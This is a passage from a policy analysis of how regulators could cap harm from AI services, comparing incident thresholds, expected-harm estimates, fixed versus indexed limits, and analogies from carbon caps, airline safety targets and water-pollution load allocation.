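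An earlier draft of the law might have allowed some harms to be added together. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion in damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Thousands of frauds committed by one gang using a model might have counted as a single scheme. The final law halved the number of people but left out schemes and courses of conduct, so it is stricter than the draft about a single large disaster but more lenient about a long series of small harms.

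The thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act describe the risks that companies must manage, not how much harm they may cause. In California, a company faces a penalty for failing to follow its own safety framework rather than for missing a standard that applies to every company.

Lawmakers have a good reason to treat catastrophes separately. A product with hundreds of millions of users could easily contribute to more than 50 deaths a year, as cars and medicines do, and a law that treated every such product as catastrophic would lose its focus on pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. But this justifies the single-incident rule only if another law covers the smaller harms.

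The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for reporting. Its definition of a serious incident includes any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single person's death or serious harm to their health. If the Act's reporting duty applied to the chatbot in the example, and the company recognised the chatbot's part in every death, the 60 deaths would produce 60 reports. An authority could add these up and compare one year with the next. But the Act doesn't set a yearly maximum, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has the job of combining the reports.

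Counting incidents also requires a rule for what counts as one incident. The Grok images could be one incident, because they came from one feature in a few days, or they could be millions. A company would prefer to merge incidents if the law limits their number, and to split them if the law sets a size threshold, as in California. A regulator could specify that harms from the same fault in the same month count as one incident, but it would have to decide this before knowing which rule would favor the company.

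### Expected harm

Expected harm avoids the problem of deciding what counts as one incident. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of attack as:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the expected number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals use a model in 10,000 attempted frauds a year, 2% succeed, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the number of attempts doubles, so does the expected harm, even if the model is no more dangerous per attempt. A company can't lower this figure by adding harmless conversations, such as homework help, because N counts only attempts at harm.

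Anterola and colleagues then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. If the same criminals would have made 8,000 attempts anyway, with a 1% success rate and the same average loss, the baseline is $4 million and the model adds $6 million. A count of harmful outputs doesn't subtract this baseline, so it includes answers that contained nothing new to criminals.

The idea of using expected harm goes back to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024. In one of their examples, an AI system must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Anterola and colleagues cite that proposal for this idea, and credit later work on risk modelling for multiplying attempts, success and harm.

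Multiplying the probability of a loss by its size discards some information that Koessler and colleagues' example keeps. A certain loss of $1 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected harm of $1 billion. A government might reasonably worry far more about the second, because a loss of $1 trillion could be impossible to recover from. It could add a separate limit on the chance of very large losses.

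### The 1.5% result for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cybercrime, starting from an outside estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, through the company's interface would add about $68 billion a year. A company would have to cut this added harm to about 1.5% of that amount (1 ÷ 68) to bring it below $1 billion a year, or to about 0.74% to bring it below $500 million.

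The 1.5% refers to harm, not customers. A company could meet the target by excluding almost all criminals while keeping nearly all its users. It could also turn away 98.5% of its users and still miss the target, if criminals were better than other users at passing its identity checks.

The researchers assumed nearly all the inputs, including the number of attempts, the chances of success and the effect of each kind of access, and they describe the results as illustrative. The $500 billion starting point is also uncertain, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since the added harm scales with it, this uncertainty alone could put the 1.5% target anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%.

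The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. About $50 billion of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most advanced. If defensive AI prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain, and the target would be about 5.5%. They are most confident that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. That conclusion holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime, but it depends on their other assumptions.

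The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a total for a whole year. They acknowledge this, and note that most of their total consists of small crimes that would never come close to $1 billion individually. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the 1.5% target. A yearly limit of $1 billion would also be much stricter than it sounds. It would allow a model to add only 0.2% to the world's cybercrime, an increase too small to notice in the global figures, even though a single attack that cost $1 billion would be a disaster.

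An expected-harm limit is also hard to enforce by observing outcomes. If a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $5 trillion disaster, its expected harm is $5 billion a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 the disaster wouldn't happen. A regulator would have to check the inputs to the estimate instead. For access, Anterola and colleagues suggest auditing how often people get past identity checks, evade monitoring, trick the model into helping, or take over other users' accounts.

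Their lowest threshold uses a test in which a model must complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. The model would need stronger safeguards once the results showed, with enough statistical confidence, that its success rate was above zero. They do not propose using the dollar estimate to trigger safeguards, which follows Koessler and colleagues' advice to use risk estimates mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

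### Turning expected harm into a number of outputs

A regulator could set a limit based on expected harm and check compliance by counting harmful outputs. Suppose it will tolerate $10 million a year in losses from scam messages written by a chatbot. If each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and a successful one costs the victim $5,000, the expected harm is $5 per message. The limit would be 2 million messages a year, and an auditor could estimate the actual number from a random sample of conversations.

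The regulator would have to know how people use the messages. If criminals send each one to 1,000 people, there are 1,000 attempts per output, and the limit falls to 2,000 messages. The regulator would also need to revise the limit when the chance of success changes, for example because email filters improve.

The same calculation gives a very different result for a weapon recipe. If each recipe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, its expected harm is $10 million, and one recipe a year would use up the regulator's whole allowance. Random sampling would almost certainly miss a single recipe, so the regulator would have to rely on tests before release and on safeguards that work the first time.

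## What a fixed total demands when usage grows

A regulator that has decided what to count still has to choose a number. If the number stays the same while a service grows, the company has to keep lowering its harm rate to comply. With a limit of C harmful outputs a day and N conversations a day:

highest permitted harm rate = C ÷ N

Under a limit of 1,200 harmful outputs a day, a service with 1 million daily conversations can have a harm rate of 1 in 833. At 100 million conversations, the same limit allows only 1 in 83,333.

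### The growth condition

Suppose use grows by a fraction g over a year and the harm rate falls by a fraction r. Together, these multiply the total by (1 + g)(1 − r), so the total doesn't rise as long as:

r ≥ g ÷ (1 + g)

| Growth in use over a year | Cut in the harm rate that holds the total steady |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| Doubling | 50% |
| Tripling | 67% |
| Tenfold | 90% |

If use doubles every year for ten years, the company has to halve its harm rate ten times to keep total harm fixed, ending at about a thousandth of the starting rate. Later halvings may be harder than the first, because a company usually fixes its easiest problems early.

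A fixed total is easier to meet when most of a company's growth is harmless, because safeguards only have to keep up with growth in the conversations where harm could occur. If a service's conversations double but those that mention suicide grow by just 20%, the company has to cut the share of those that get harmful responses by 17%, rather than the 50% it would need if they had doubled too.

A company that starts well below the limit has time before the limit affects it:

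years until the limit = ln(limit ÷ current total) ÷ ln((1 + g)(1 − r))

Suppose the invented service has 1 million conversations a day, of which 300 are harmful, and its limit is 1,200 harmful conversations a day. Use doubles every year, risky use grows at the same pace, and the company cuts its harm rate by 30% a year. The daily total of harmful conversations then grows by 40% a year (2 × 0.7 = 1.4) and reaches the limit in about 4.1 years, even though the harm rate has fallen to less than a quarter of what it was.

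Improving slightly faster helps a fast-growing service more than a much higher limit does. Raising the limit to 2,400 would give the company only two more years. Cutting the harm rate by 40% a year instead of 30% would give it three and a half more years, and at 50% the company would never reach the limit.

### How fast AI use is growing

The earlier ChatGPT user figures give an idea of what the condition would have required. The table converts them to a yearly pace and assumes that use and exposure grew at the same rate as the number of users.

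| Period | Weekly users | Growth at a yearly pace | Yearly cut in the harm rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to January 2025 | 140 million to 300 million | 2.1-fold | 53% |
| January to December 2025 | 300 million to 850 million | 3.1-fold | 68% |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | 1.4-fold | 30% |

The last row covers only four months, a short period to extrapolate from. But user growth has to slow eventually, because a service with 900 million weekly users cannot triple many more times. A fixed total would therefore be hardest to meet in a service's early years, unless the service started far below the limit.

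Use per person has no such ceiling, especially with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person typing each instruction. Someone who used to send a chatbot 20 messages a day might leave an agent to take 2,000 actions overnight, such as opening web pages, editing files and sending emails. That is a hundredfold increase with no new users. If every action were equally risky, the company would need to cut the harm rate per action by 99% to hold the total steady.

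Most of those actions are probably as harmless as homework help. Reading a file rarely hurts anyone, while sending an email or making a payment might. Counting users would miss the growth, but a regulator could count only actions that affect something outside the user's own computer, which would bring the measure of use closer to exposure.

### What a company can do at the limit

In the fifth year, the invented service would have 32 million conversations a day and 1,613 harmful outputs. It would have to eliminate 413 of them to comply. It has five options, most of which would leave somebody worse off.

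The company can improve its safeguards faster. The harm rate would have to fall by 48% that year instead of 30%. This is the only option that reduces harm without taking anything away from users, but it takes research time and may delay new models. The research also may not succeed by the deadline.

The company can refuse more borderline requests. Suppose it finds a category in which 1 request in 50 leads to a harmful output. To prevent 413 harmful outputs a day, it has to refuse about 20,650 requests, about 20,240 of them harmless. A sensible company blocks the riskiest requests first, so a smaller share of the next category will lead to harm. If that share is 1 in 200, the company refuses 199 harmless requests for each harmful output it prevents.

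A company can restrict a risky feature or group of users, as X did when it limited Grok's image generation to paying customers. People who used the feature harmlessly lose it too. The harm may also move to wherever the feature is still available.

The company can stay within the limit by not growing, either by raising prices or by putting new customers on a waiting list. S&P Global (2025) notes that companies could similarly comply with a cap in China's planned carbon market by cutting production. At its fifth-year harm rate, the invented service could handle 23.8 million conversations a day within the limit and would turn away 8.2 million. If those users stopped using AI, the total would be 1,200 harmful outputs. But if they moved to a rival with twice the harm rate, they would get 826 harmful outputs there, and the two companies together would produce 2,026, compared with 1,613 without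 the limit. A limit on one company can therefore increase harm overall if its competitors have higher harm rates and room to grow.

The last option is to find fewer cases, by searching less or narrowing the definition of harm. This is the cheapest option for the company but does nothing for victims, so the regulator has to set both the sample and the definition in advance.

### Four ways to write the limit

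A regulator that expects usage to grow could lower the limit on total harmful outputs each year, raise it by a formula, or keep it fixed but use it to trigger a review rather than a penalty.

For the formula, carbon policy offers a model. Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003), in *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, combine a fixed limit with one that follows economic growth. Translated into the terms of AI harm, their formula is:

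indexed limit = (1 − η) × fixed total + η × (fixed total ÷ expected use) × actual use

The regulator chooses η, the degree of indexing, between 0 and 1. The limit is a fixed total when η is 0 and a rate-based limit when η is 1, because the permitted total is then proportional to use. If use is as expected, the permitted total is the same for any η.

The table applies the designs to the invented service. The declining total starts at 1,200 and falls by 10% a year. For the indexed limit, η is 0.5. The regulator expected use to grow by 50% a year, but use doubles.

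| Year | Conversations a day | Harmful outputs a day | Fixed total | Declining total | Indexed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 300 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 2 million | 420 | 1,200 | 1,080 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 4 million | 588 | 1,200 | 972 | 1,667 |
| 3 | 8 million | 823 | 1,200 | 875 | 2,022 |
| 4 | 16 million | 1,152 | 1,200 | 787 | 2,496 |
| 5 | 32 million | 1,613 | 1,200 | 709 | 3,128 |

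The company reaches the declining total after about 3.1 years, a year before it would reach the fixed one. From then on, it has to cut its harm rate by 55% a year if use keeps doubling. The indexed limit wouldn't affect it for more than 14 years, partly because the regulator's forecast was too low, so every year of unexpected growth made the limit more generous.

A worse fault of the indexed limit in this form is that it rises with every conversation, including harmless ones, which makes dilution possible again. Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, similarly warn that companies may increase output to earn a higher carbon limit. They consider this unlikely for a whole country but possible for an industry or a product. *Output and Attribute Based Carbon Regulation*, a 2019 research summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, favors indexing a cap to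 things outside companies' control, such as fuel prices or GDP, rather than to their output. A limit on scam messages could similarly follow the number of fraud attempts that banks report across the economy, which an AI company can't raise by signing up more students.

A review trigger would use the fixed total of 1,200, and the company would still cross it after about 4.1 years. But the company could keep operating while the regulator found out why the total had risen. If it had risen because more people in crisis were using a chatbot that treated them better than before, the regulator might raise the limit. If the safeguards had got worse, it could order a fix. The review would delay any fix, and if it took six months and nothing changed in the meantime, the service would produce about 20,000 harmful outputs above the limit. The regulator might also approve every increase, in which case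 the trigger would only be a reporting rule.

### What economists found about carbon caps

Climate economists have compared fixed and flexible limits for decades. An absolute cap limits how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a country emits in a year. An intensity limit restricts the tonnes emitted per unit of output, usually per dollar of GDP. It corresponds to a limit on the rate of AI harm.

Ellerman and Sue Wing argue that a limit on total emissions and a limit on emissions per unit of economic output are equivalent if everyone knows how fast the economy will grow, since a regulator can convert one into the other. They differ when the forecast is wrong. Ellerman and Sue Wing simulated both limits for Germany in 2010, assuming the economy had grown by an average of 0.7%, 2.4% or 3.7% a year since 1995. The carbon price in their results is the cost of eliminating the last tonne of emissions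 needed to comply.

| | Slow growth | Expected growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap: emissions (million tonnes of carbon) | 215 | 215 | 215 |
| Absolute cap: carbon price per tonne | $0 | $148 | $324 |
| Intensity limit: emissions (million tonnes of carbon) | 171 | 215 | 255 |
| Intensity limit: carbon price per tonne | $122 | $148 | $173 |

Under the cap, fast growth more than doubles the carbon price, and slow growth cuts it to zero because Germany would meet the cap anyway. Under the intensity limit, the price varies by less than 20%, but emissions vary instead.

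The slow-growth column shows that an intensity limit is stricter than a fixed total when growth is slower than expected, although it is commonly assumed to be always weaker. The same would be true for AI. Suppose a regulator expects a service to have 10 million conversations a day and is choosing between a total of 1,000 harmful outputs and a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the service shrinks to 4 million conversations, the total still allows 1,000 harmful outputs, but the rate allows only 400.

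Ellerman and Sue Wing also argue that intensity limits can reduce emissions if intensity falls faster than GDP grows. This rule of thumb works well for an economy growing by 3% a year, which needs a 2.9% cut in intensity to hold emissions constant. It is misleading for AI, because a service whose usage doubles needs a 50% cut in its harm rate to hold total harm constant, rather than the 100% the rule implies.

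Whether the flexibility is worth having depends on how damage adds up. According to a 1974 result by the economist Martin Weitzman, on which both papers build, a fixed quantity is better if each extra unit does much more damage than the one before. A price is better if damage per unit is roughly constant and the cost of cutting rises steeply. Newell and Pizer assume that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so they prefer a carbon tax to either kind of cap. Scam messages also do about the same damage each. The AI counterpart of a carbon tax would be a fine for each harmful output, somewhat like the $1,000 per violation that injured people can claim under California's SB 243. This reasoning doesn't extend to weapon recipes, where the first output may do nearly all the damage.

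If a regulator wants a cap anyway, Newell and Pizer derive a test for whether to index it. An ordinary indexed limit, which rises in proportion to the index, beats a fixed one when:

variation in the index ÷ (variation in the best total × correlation) < about 2

Variation means the standard deviation divided by the average. The best total is the one the regulator would have chosen if it had known the true cost of compliance, and the correlation is between that cost and the index. A good index moves with the cost of compliance and doesn't swing so widely that the limit overshoots. Newell and Pizer applied a version of this test to 19 high-emission countries. The ratio was below 2 in nine of them, including the United States (1.1) and China (1.4), which favors an intensity limit there. In Japan it was 4.0, so a fixed cap would do better unless Japan planned to cut emissions by more than half.

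An index based on all conversations would probably fail this test for AI. Suppose a service's conversations vary by 60% around the forecast, the best total varies by 20%, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5), or 6, so a fixed total is better. If the regulator instead used risky conversations as the index, and these varied by 30% with a correlation of 0.9, the ratio would be about 1.7 and the indexed limit would be better. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers only illustrate what a regulator would need to find out.

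### Paired goals for American power plants

EPA's Clean Power Plan of 2015 gave states goals for existing power plants both as a rate, in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity, and as a total mass, in tons per year, and let each state choose between them. EPA had published a notice in November 2014 on translating rate goals into mass goals, and Mannix cites that notice in a comment on the proposed rule.

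Converting a rate goal into a mass goal requires a forecast of how much electricity each state will generate, and letting states choose between the two goals gives them an incentive to exploit errors in that forecast. Suppose two states are each expected to generate 100 million megawatt-hours at a permitted rate of half a ton per megawatt-hour, or 50 million tons each. One then grows to 120 million megawatt-hours and the other shrinks to 80 million. They could emit 60 million and 40 million tons under rate goals, or 50 million each under mass goals, for a total of 100 million either way. But if the growing state chooses the rate goal and the shrinking state chooses the mass goal, they can emit 110 million tons in total.

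If AI companies could choose between a limit on their harm rate and a limit on their total harmful outputs, each would pick the more lenient one. A start-up would pick the rate limit, and an established company with falling traffic would pick the total. A regulator that wants to use both limits should apply both to every company.

The plan's rate-based standards also had the drawback that Newell and Pizer describe. According to the abstract of *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, such standards encourage companies to produce more than is efficient, but they may still do better for electricity, where demand is very hard to predict. Neither argument was tested in practice, because the Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect.

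### China's slow move to a cap

China still uses intensity limits, though it plans to replace them. Its current five-year plan, published in March 2026, requires a 17% cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP between 2025 and 2030. China could meet this target even as emissions rise if its economy grows by more than 20.5% in those five years, or about 3.8% a year. At 5% a year, emissions could rise by 6%.

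The limits on particular industries leave more room for emissions to grow. CREA's *Beyond the headline targets* (2026) examines a plan to cut emissions per unit of electricity by at least 10% by 2030. If generation grows by 5% a year, emissions from power plants could still increase by about 15%. In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*, economist Zhang Shuwei says that if growth comes from heavy industry or data centres, cuts in carbon intensity will rely more on the "dilution effect" of economic growth than on burning less fuel. American pollution law also uses the word "dilution".

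Chinese officials had also said that "dual control", which limits both total emissions and intensity, would start during the current plan. But Patel (2026) reports in *Q&A* that the plan contains no cap on total emissions and no details of when one will begin. A more detailed climate plan followed in July. Xinhua's *China targets 17-pct cut in carbon intensity by 2030 under new climate plan* (2026) mentions dual control again but gives a number only for intensity.

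China's national carbon market is closer to an absolute limit. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 4 September 2025* (2025) reports that, under an August 2025 guideline, some industries will get absolute caps from 2027 and the whole market should essentially work by cap and trade by 2030. For now, companies still receive free allowances based on their emissions per unit of product. The newspaper report *全国碳市场配额分配相关方案印发* (刘, 2026) confirms this for power plants' 2025 and 2026 allowances and for steel, cement and aluminium producers' 2026 allowances.

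CREA says China's carbon market is moving towards total limits in sectors where emissions are already relatively stable. The Center for Global Sustainability (2026) likewise expects a national cap only after emissions peak. That may be soon, since People's Daily's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026) reports a projected 0.9% fall in fossil-fuel emissions this year. China would then adopt a total limit after growth no longer made it expensive.

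Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* calls the plan a missed opportunity because intensity targets allow emissions to rise. But Larsen, writing for the London School of Economics, sees "sensible foresight" in the weaker targets and argues that they don't mean China has given up on a green transition. An AI regulator that followed China's example would wait until use levelled off before fixing a total. The limit would be easier to meet, but there would be no fixed total in the years when harmful outputs were likely to grow fastest.

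### The airline accident target

Airlines faced the same problem in the 1990s. The rate of fatal accidents had dropped steeply between 1950 and 1970 and then levelled off, while traffic kept growing. Boeing warned that, if the rate didn't fall, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. A White House commission chaired by Vice President Al Gore repeated this warning in its 1997 report and recommended that the United States cut its fatal accident rate by a factor of five within ten years.

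The commission was worried about the total but set a target for the rate, a fivefold cut in ten years. That is about 15% a year, enough to offset traffic growth of up to 17% a year, so the number of crashes would fall under any plausible forecast. Besides fixing a total or indexing it, then, a regulator can deal with growth by setting a rate limit that tightens faster than use is likely to grow.

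Government and industry then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents and chose the measures most likely to prevent deaths, such as systems that warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration credits this work with an 83% fall in the risk of death in American commercial aviation between 1998 and 2008. Newer aircraft and better training would have reduced the risk somewhat without a target. But the weekly crashes never happened, even though traffic grew, and no airline had to stop expanding.

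AI companies would find this harder to copy because use of their products grows much faster. At 4% a year, air traffic takes about 26 years to grow by the same factor as ChatGPT's weekly users did between January and December 2025. A service whose use doubles every year would have to cut its harm rate by 99.9% over ten years to keep total harm constant.

Airlines also had a stronger reason to cooperate. A crash kills an airline's own passengers and crew, destroys its aircraft and frightens away customers. An AI company may never hear about a fraud committed with its chatbot.

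### How well regulators can measure each total

Airliner crashes are easy to count because they are rare and public, investigators examine nearly all of them, and nobody can lower the number by looking less carefully. So air-safety officials could tell within a few years whether the rate was falling.

Analysts can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, because a tonne of a given type of coal releases a fairly predictable amount. China also requires large emitters to report their emissions. Its list for 2027 has 3,746 companies, according to 每日经济新闻's *全国碳市场2027年度重点排放单位名录公布 共纳入3746家* (2026), a news item from a Chinese business newspaper. The listed companies are in four industries and emit at least 26,000 tonnes a year each, and they must also surrender allowances.

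Even with these advantages, a change in measurement can undo a limit. China's previous plan required an 18% cut in carbon intensity from 2020 to 2025. Yearly official figures added up to a cut of only 12.4%, but in March 2026 the government reported 17.7%. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, attributes the improvement to a new definition. The new definition appears to leave out fossil fuels that the chemical industry uses as raw materials, which had grown quickly, and to add emissions from processes such as cement-making, which had shrunk. The change lowered the emissions growth implied by the official figures from 14% to 7%, a difference of about 730 million tonnes a year.

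Myllyvirta could explain only about half of that difference by the change in scope, which leaves about 380 million tonnes unaccounted for. A second article in Dialogue Earth is more favourable, arguing that the broader measure prepares China for an absolute cap and doesn't change its international pledge. This debate is possible because China publishes its fuel use and industrial output, which outsiders can use to check the official result.

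Outsiders have no such check on harmful outputs. Nothing like a coal purchase predicts their number, and the companies own the logs. If OpenAI or Anthropic changed its definition of a harmful response, only that company could recalculate the old figures. A regulator that sets a total for AI therefore needs access to samples before it needs a precise limit.

Mengesha and colleagues allowed for their estimates of harmful conversations to be off by a factor of two in either direction. In the invented service, where the total grows by 40% a year, an error of that size would put the estimated date of crossing the limit about two years too early or too late. That is a long time to miss a breach of the limit, or to restrict a company that is still within it. But the error only shifts the date, because a total that keeps growing at that pace will eventually exceed the limit by more than any plausible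 error. A regulator could guard against a late finding by starting a review when the estimate reaches 600, half the limit, since the true total might already be 1,200.

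## Dividing a total among companies

Limiting each company's harmful outputs does not limit the total across all companies. If each company may produce 1,200 harmful outputs a day, ten companies may produce 12,000, and each new company raises the allowed total by 1,200. To cap the harm the public faces, a regulator has to set one total for all companies and decide how much of it each company gets.

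### Merging and splitting

When two services merge, their harm totals add up but their harm rates average out. Suppose two services each produce 800 harmful outputs a day under a limit of 1,200. If one buys the other, the merged company produces 1,600 and breaks the limit, although nothing has changed for users or victims. Conversely, a company that produces 2,000 harmful outputs a day could comply by splitting into two companies that produce 1,000 each. If each gets the old limit of 1,200, together they may produce 2,400, twice what the original company was allowed.

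Under a rate-based limit, a company whose harm rate is too high can comply by merging with a company whose rate is lower. Suppose a companion app has 1 million conversations a day and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, which fails a limit of 1 in 5,000. If an office-software company with 9 million conversations a day and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 buys the app, the merged company produces 1,900 harmful outputs in 10 million conversations, or about 1 in 5,263. The merged company passes, even though the total number of harmful outputs hasn't changed.

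A regulator can close the loophole in total-based limits by treating companies under common ownership as one. A merged company would keep the sum of the two old limits, and the halves of a split company would share the original limit. Setting limits for new companies is harder because they have no old limit to inherit.

### When users move to a worse service

When a limit pushes users to a rival, the damage depends on how much higher the rival's harm rate is. Suppose service A has a billion conversations a month and a harm rate of 1 in a million, while service B has 10 million conversations a month and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. Each produces 1,000 harmful outputs a month. A regulator then limits A to 900. A could comply by improving its safeguards enough to cut its harm rate by 10%, but instead it turns away 100 million conversations, which all go to B and are subject to B's harm rate.

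| | Conversations before | Harmful outputs before | Conversations after | Harmful outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 1 billion | 1,000 | 900 million | 900 |
| Service B | 10 million | 1,000 | 110 million | 11,000 |
| Total | 1.01 billion | 2,000 | 1.01 billion | 11,900 |

The limit prevents 100 harmful outputs at A and causes 10,000 at B. At these rates, turning people away reduces total harm only if fewer than 1% of the displaced conversations move to B.

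The effect of moving conversations from A to B depends on why B's rate is higher. If B has weaker safeguards, each conversation that moves may become 100 times as dangerous. But if B's safeguards are as good as A's and its users are riskier, a homework conversation is as harmless on B as it was on A, and the combined total stays at 2,000.

Misusers may also switch services at a different rate from ordinary users. If A raises its prices, students may leave while fraudsters, who make money from the service, stay and pay. A would then lose harmless conversations but keep most of its harmful ones. If A bans suspected criminals instead, they have a strong motive to find another service. Suppose 1 million of A's conversations produce 100 harmful outputs, and B is 100 times as likely to comply with the same requests. Moving just those conversations to B would cause 10,000 harmful outputs there,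 the same number as moving 100 million ordinary conversations.

B may face a limit too. If that limit is 1,000 harmful outputs, B would have to cut its harm rate by 91% before it could accept all of A's displaced users. The displacement objection therefore applies mainly to limiting one company but not its competitors. It still applies where users can switch to services that the regulator can't control, such as foreign ones or models on their own computers.

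Companies can also move to another country. *AI Cap-and-Trade* calls this "AI leakage" and proposes free allowances to give companies less reason to relocate. Free allowances might keep A in the country, but they wouldn't stop its users from switching to B.

### Rivals in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies already make a version of this argument about catastrophic risks. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) abandons that approach because of a "collective action problem": if one careful developer pauses, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

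Some commitments in an appendix depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their safety measures, again delaying if necessary. The appendix does not firmly commit Anthropic to delaying when a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

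OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. That last condition isn't much of a constraint if the rival is small. In the example, A could let its harm rate rise to 1 in 20,000, half of B's, and produce 50,000 harmful outputs a month. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent that. These rules may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

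Google DeepMind takes a similar view. Anterola and colleagues quote the company's statement that its framework will reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. But none of the three frameworks gives a figure for the risk society should accept from all developers together, or divides that risk among them.

### How water law divides a total

American water law does both for polluted rivers and lakes. When a body of water fails its quality standards, the state has to calculate a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the most of a given pollutant that can enter while the water still meets the standard. EPA's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the formula, which in words is:

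TMDL = shares for point sources + shares for nonpoint sources + margin of safety

Point sources, such as sewage works, need discharge permits. Nonpoint sources include farm runoff and natural background pollution. The state estimates how much pollution the water can take and how much it now receives, then divides the allowable amount among the sources. A margin of safety accounts for errors in these estimates.

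Some states also keep a share for growth. Rules from the Wisconsin Legislature set aside "reserve capacity" for new or expanding point sources. For one stretch of water, labelled K106, Wisconsin DNR, the state's natural resources department, allows 487 pounds of phosphorus a year. Nonpoint sources and natural background get 460 pounds, most of it for farms. Existing point sources get 4.5 pounds, and the reserve is 22 pounds, almost five times as much. In the Chesapeake Bay, by contrast, EPA (2015) expects states to offset any new or increased pollution with cuts elsewhere.

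Officials then write the point sources' shares into their permits. Nonpoint sources mostly don't need permits, so the law relies largely on voluntary measures and subsidies, which have worked less well. In a survey for GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, state officials said that 83% of long-established TMDLs had met their targets for point sources, but only 20% had met those for nonpoint sources. Pollution had fallen in many waters, but few had fully recovered. Outside experts examined 25 of the TMDLs and found that 12 did not specify clearly, or at all, what anyone had to do. The Water Environment Federation (2014) reports that GAO expected the problems from nonpoint pollution to take more than 1,000 years to fix at past rates of funding and restoration.

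The country now has over 75,000 TMDLs. In *Dirty Water*, Brett (2025) found that states had removed 35,550 waters from their lists of polluted waters between 1997 and 2017, but had recorded only two as meeting the standard. About three-quarters came off the list because they had an approved TMDL. In a random sample of 1,993 waters from that group, about 3% showed lasting improvement, which Brett extrapolates to about 1% of all waters with TMDLs. This test misses any improvement too small to meet the standard, and it doesn't compare these waters with similar ones that have no TMDL. Brett also notes major improvements in the Chesapeake Bay.

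Dividing a total evidently does little unless somebody has to obey the resulting limits. Point sources met their targets far more often than other sources because regulators could write those targets into permits. But on the K106 stretch, shutting down every existing point source would free up less than 1% of the permitted phosphorus.

A total for AI would also lack the scientific basis of a TMDL. A river can absorb some phosphorus and still support fish, so scientists can estimate a safe amount. But every fraud harms someone, so a regulator would have to choose how much harm to tolerate.

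### Shares for AI companies

A regulator could still borrow the formula. Suppose it limits the total to 2,000 harmful outputs a month and reserves 500 for models that people run on their own computers, 150 for new companies and 150 as a margin of safety. That leaves 1,200 for services A and B, which now produce 1,000 each. Suppose also that harm could occur in 5 million of A's conversations and 1 million of B's.

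| Basis for the shares | A's share | B's share | Cut A needs | Cut B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,188 | 12 | None | 99% |
| Exposure | 1,000 | 200 | None | 80% |
| Equal shares | 600 | 600 | 40% | 40% |
| Past harmful outputs | 600 | 600 | 40% | 40% |

Dividing the total in proportion to each company's conversations gives every company the same permitted harm rate, which brings back the problem of dilution. Exposure is a better basis if auditors measure it, because companies would gain from exaggerating it.

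*AI Cap-and-Trade* rejects dividing its computing allowances equally as unfair to companies with hundreds of millions of users, which might have to serve fewer people. This argument is weaker for limits on harmful outputs, because company A can also comply by lowering its harm rate. But equal shares would reward companies for splitting up, and would allow a start-up with 1,000 users the same 600 harmful outputs as A.

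Shares based on past harm, known in carbon markets as grandfathering, treat B generously even though its harm rate is 100 times A's. They could also encourage companies to put off improvements until the regulator has measured the baseline. Carbon markets more often use benchmarking, which *AI Cap-and-Trade* adopts:

allowance = output × benchmark × adjustment for the company

For AI harm, a company's share of the total would be its number of conversations multiplied by a benchmark harm rate. Unless the regulator keeps lowering the benchmark, this amounts to a limit on the harm rate.

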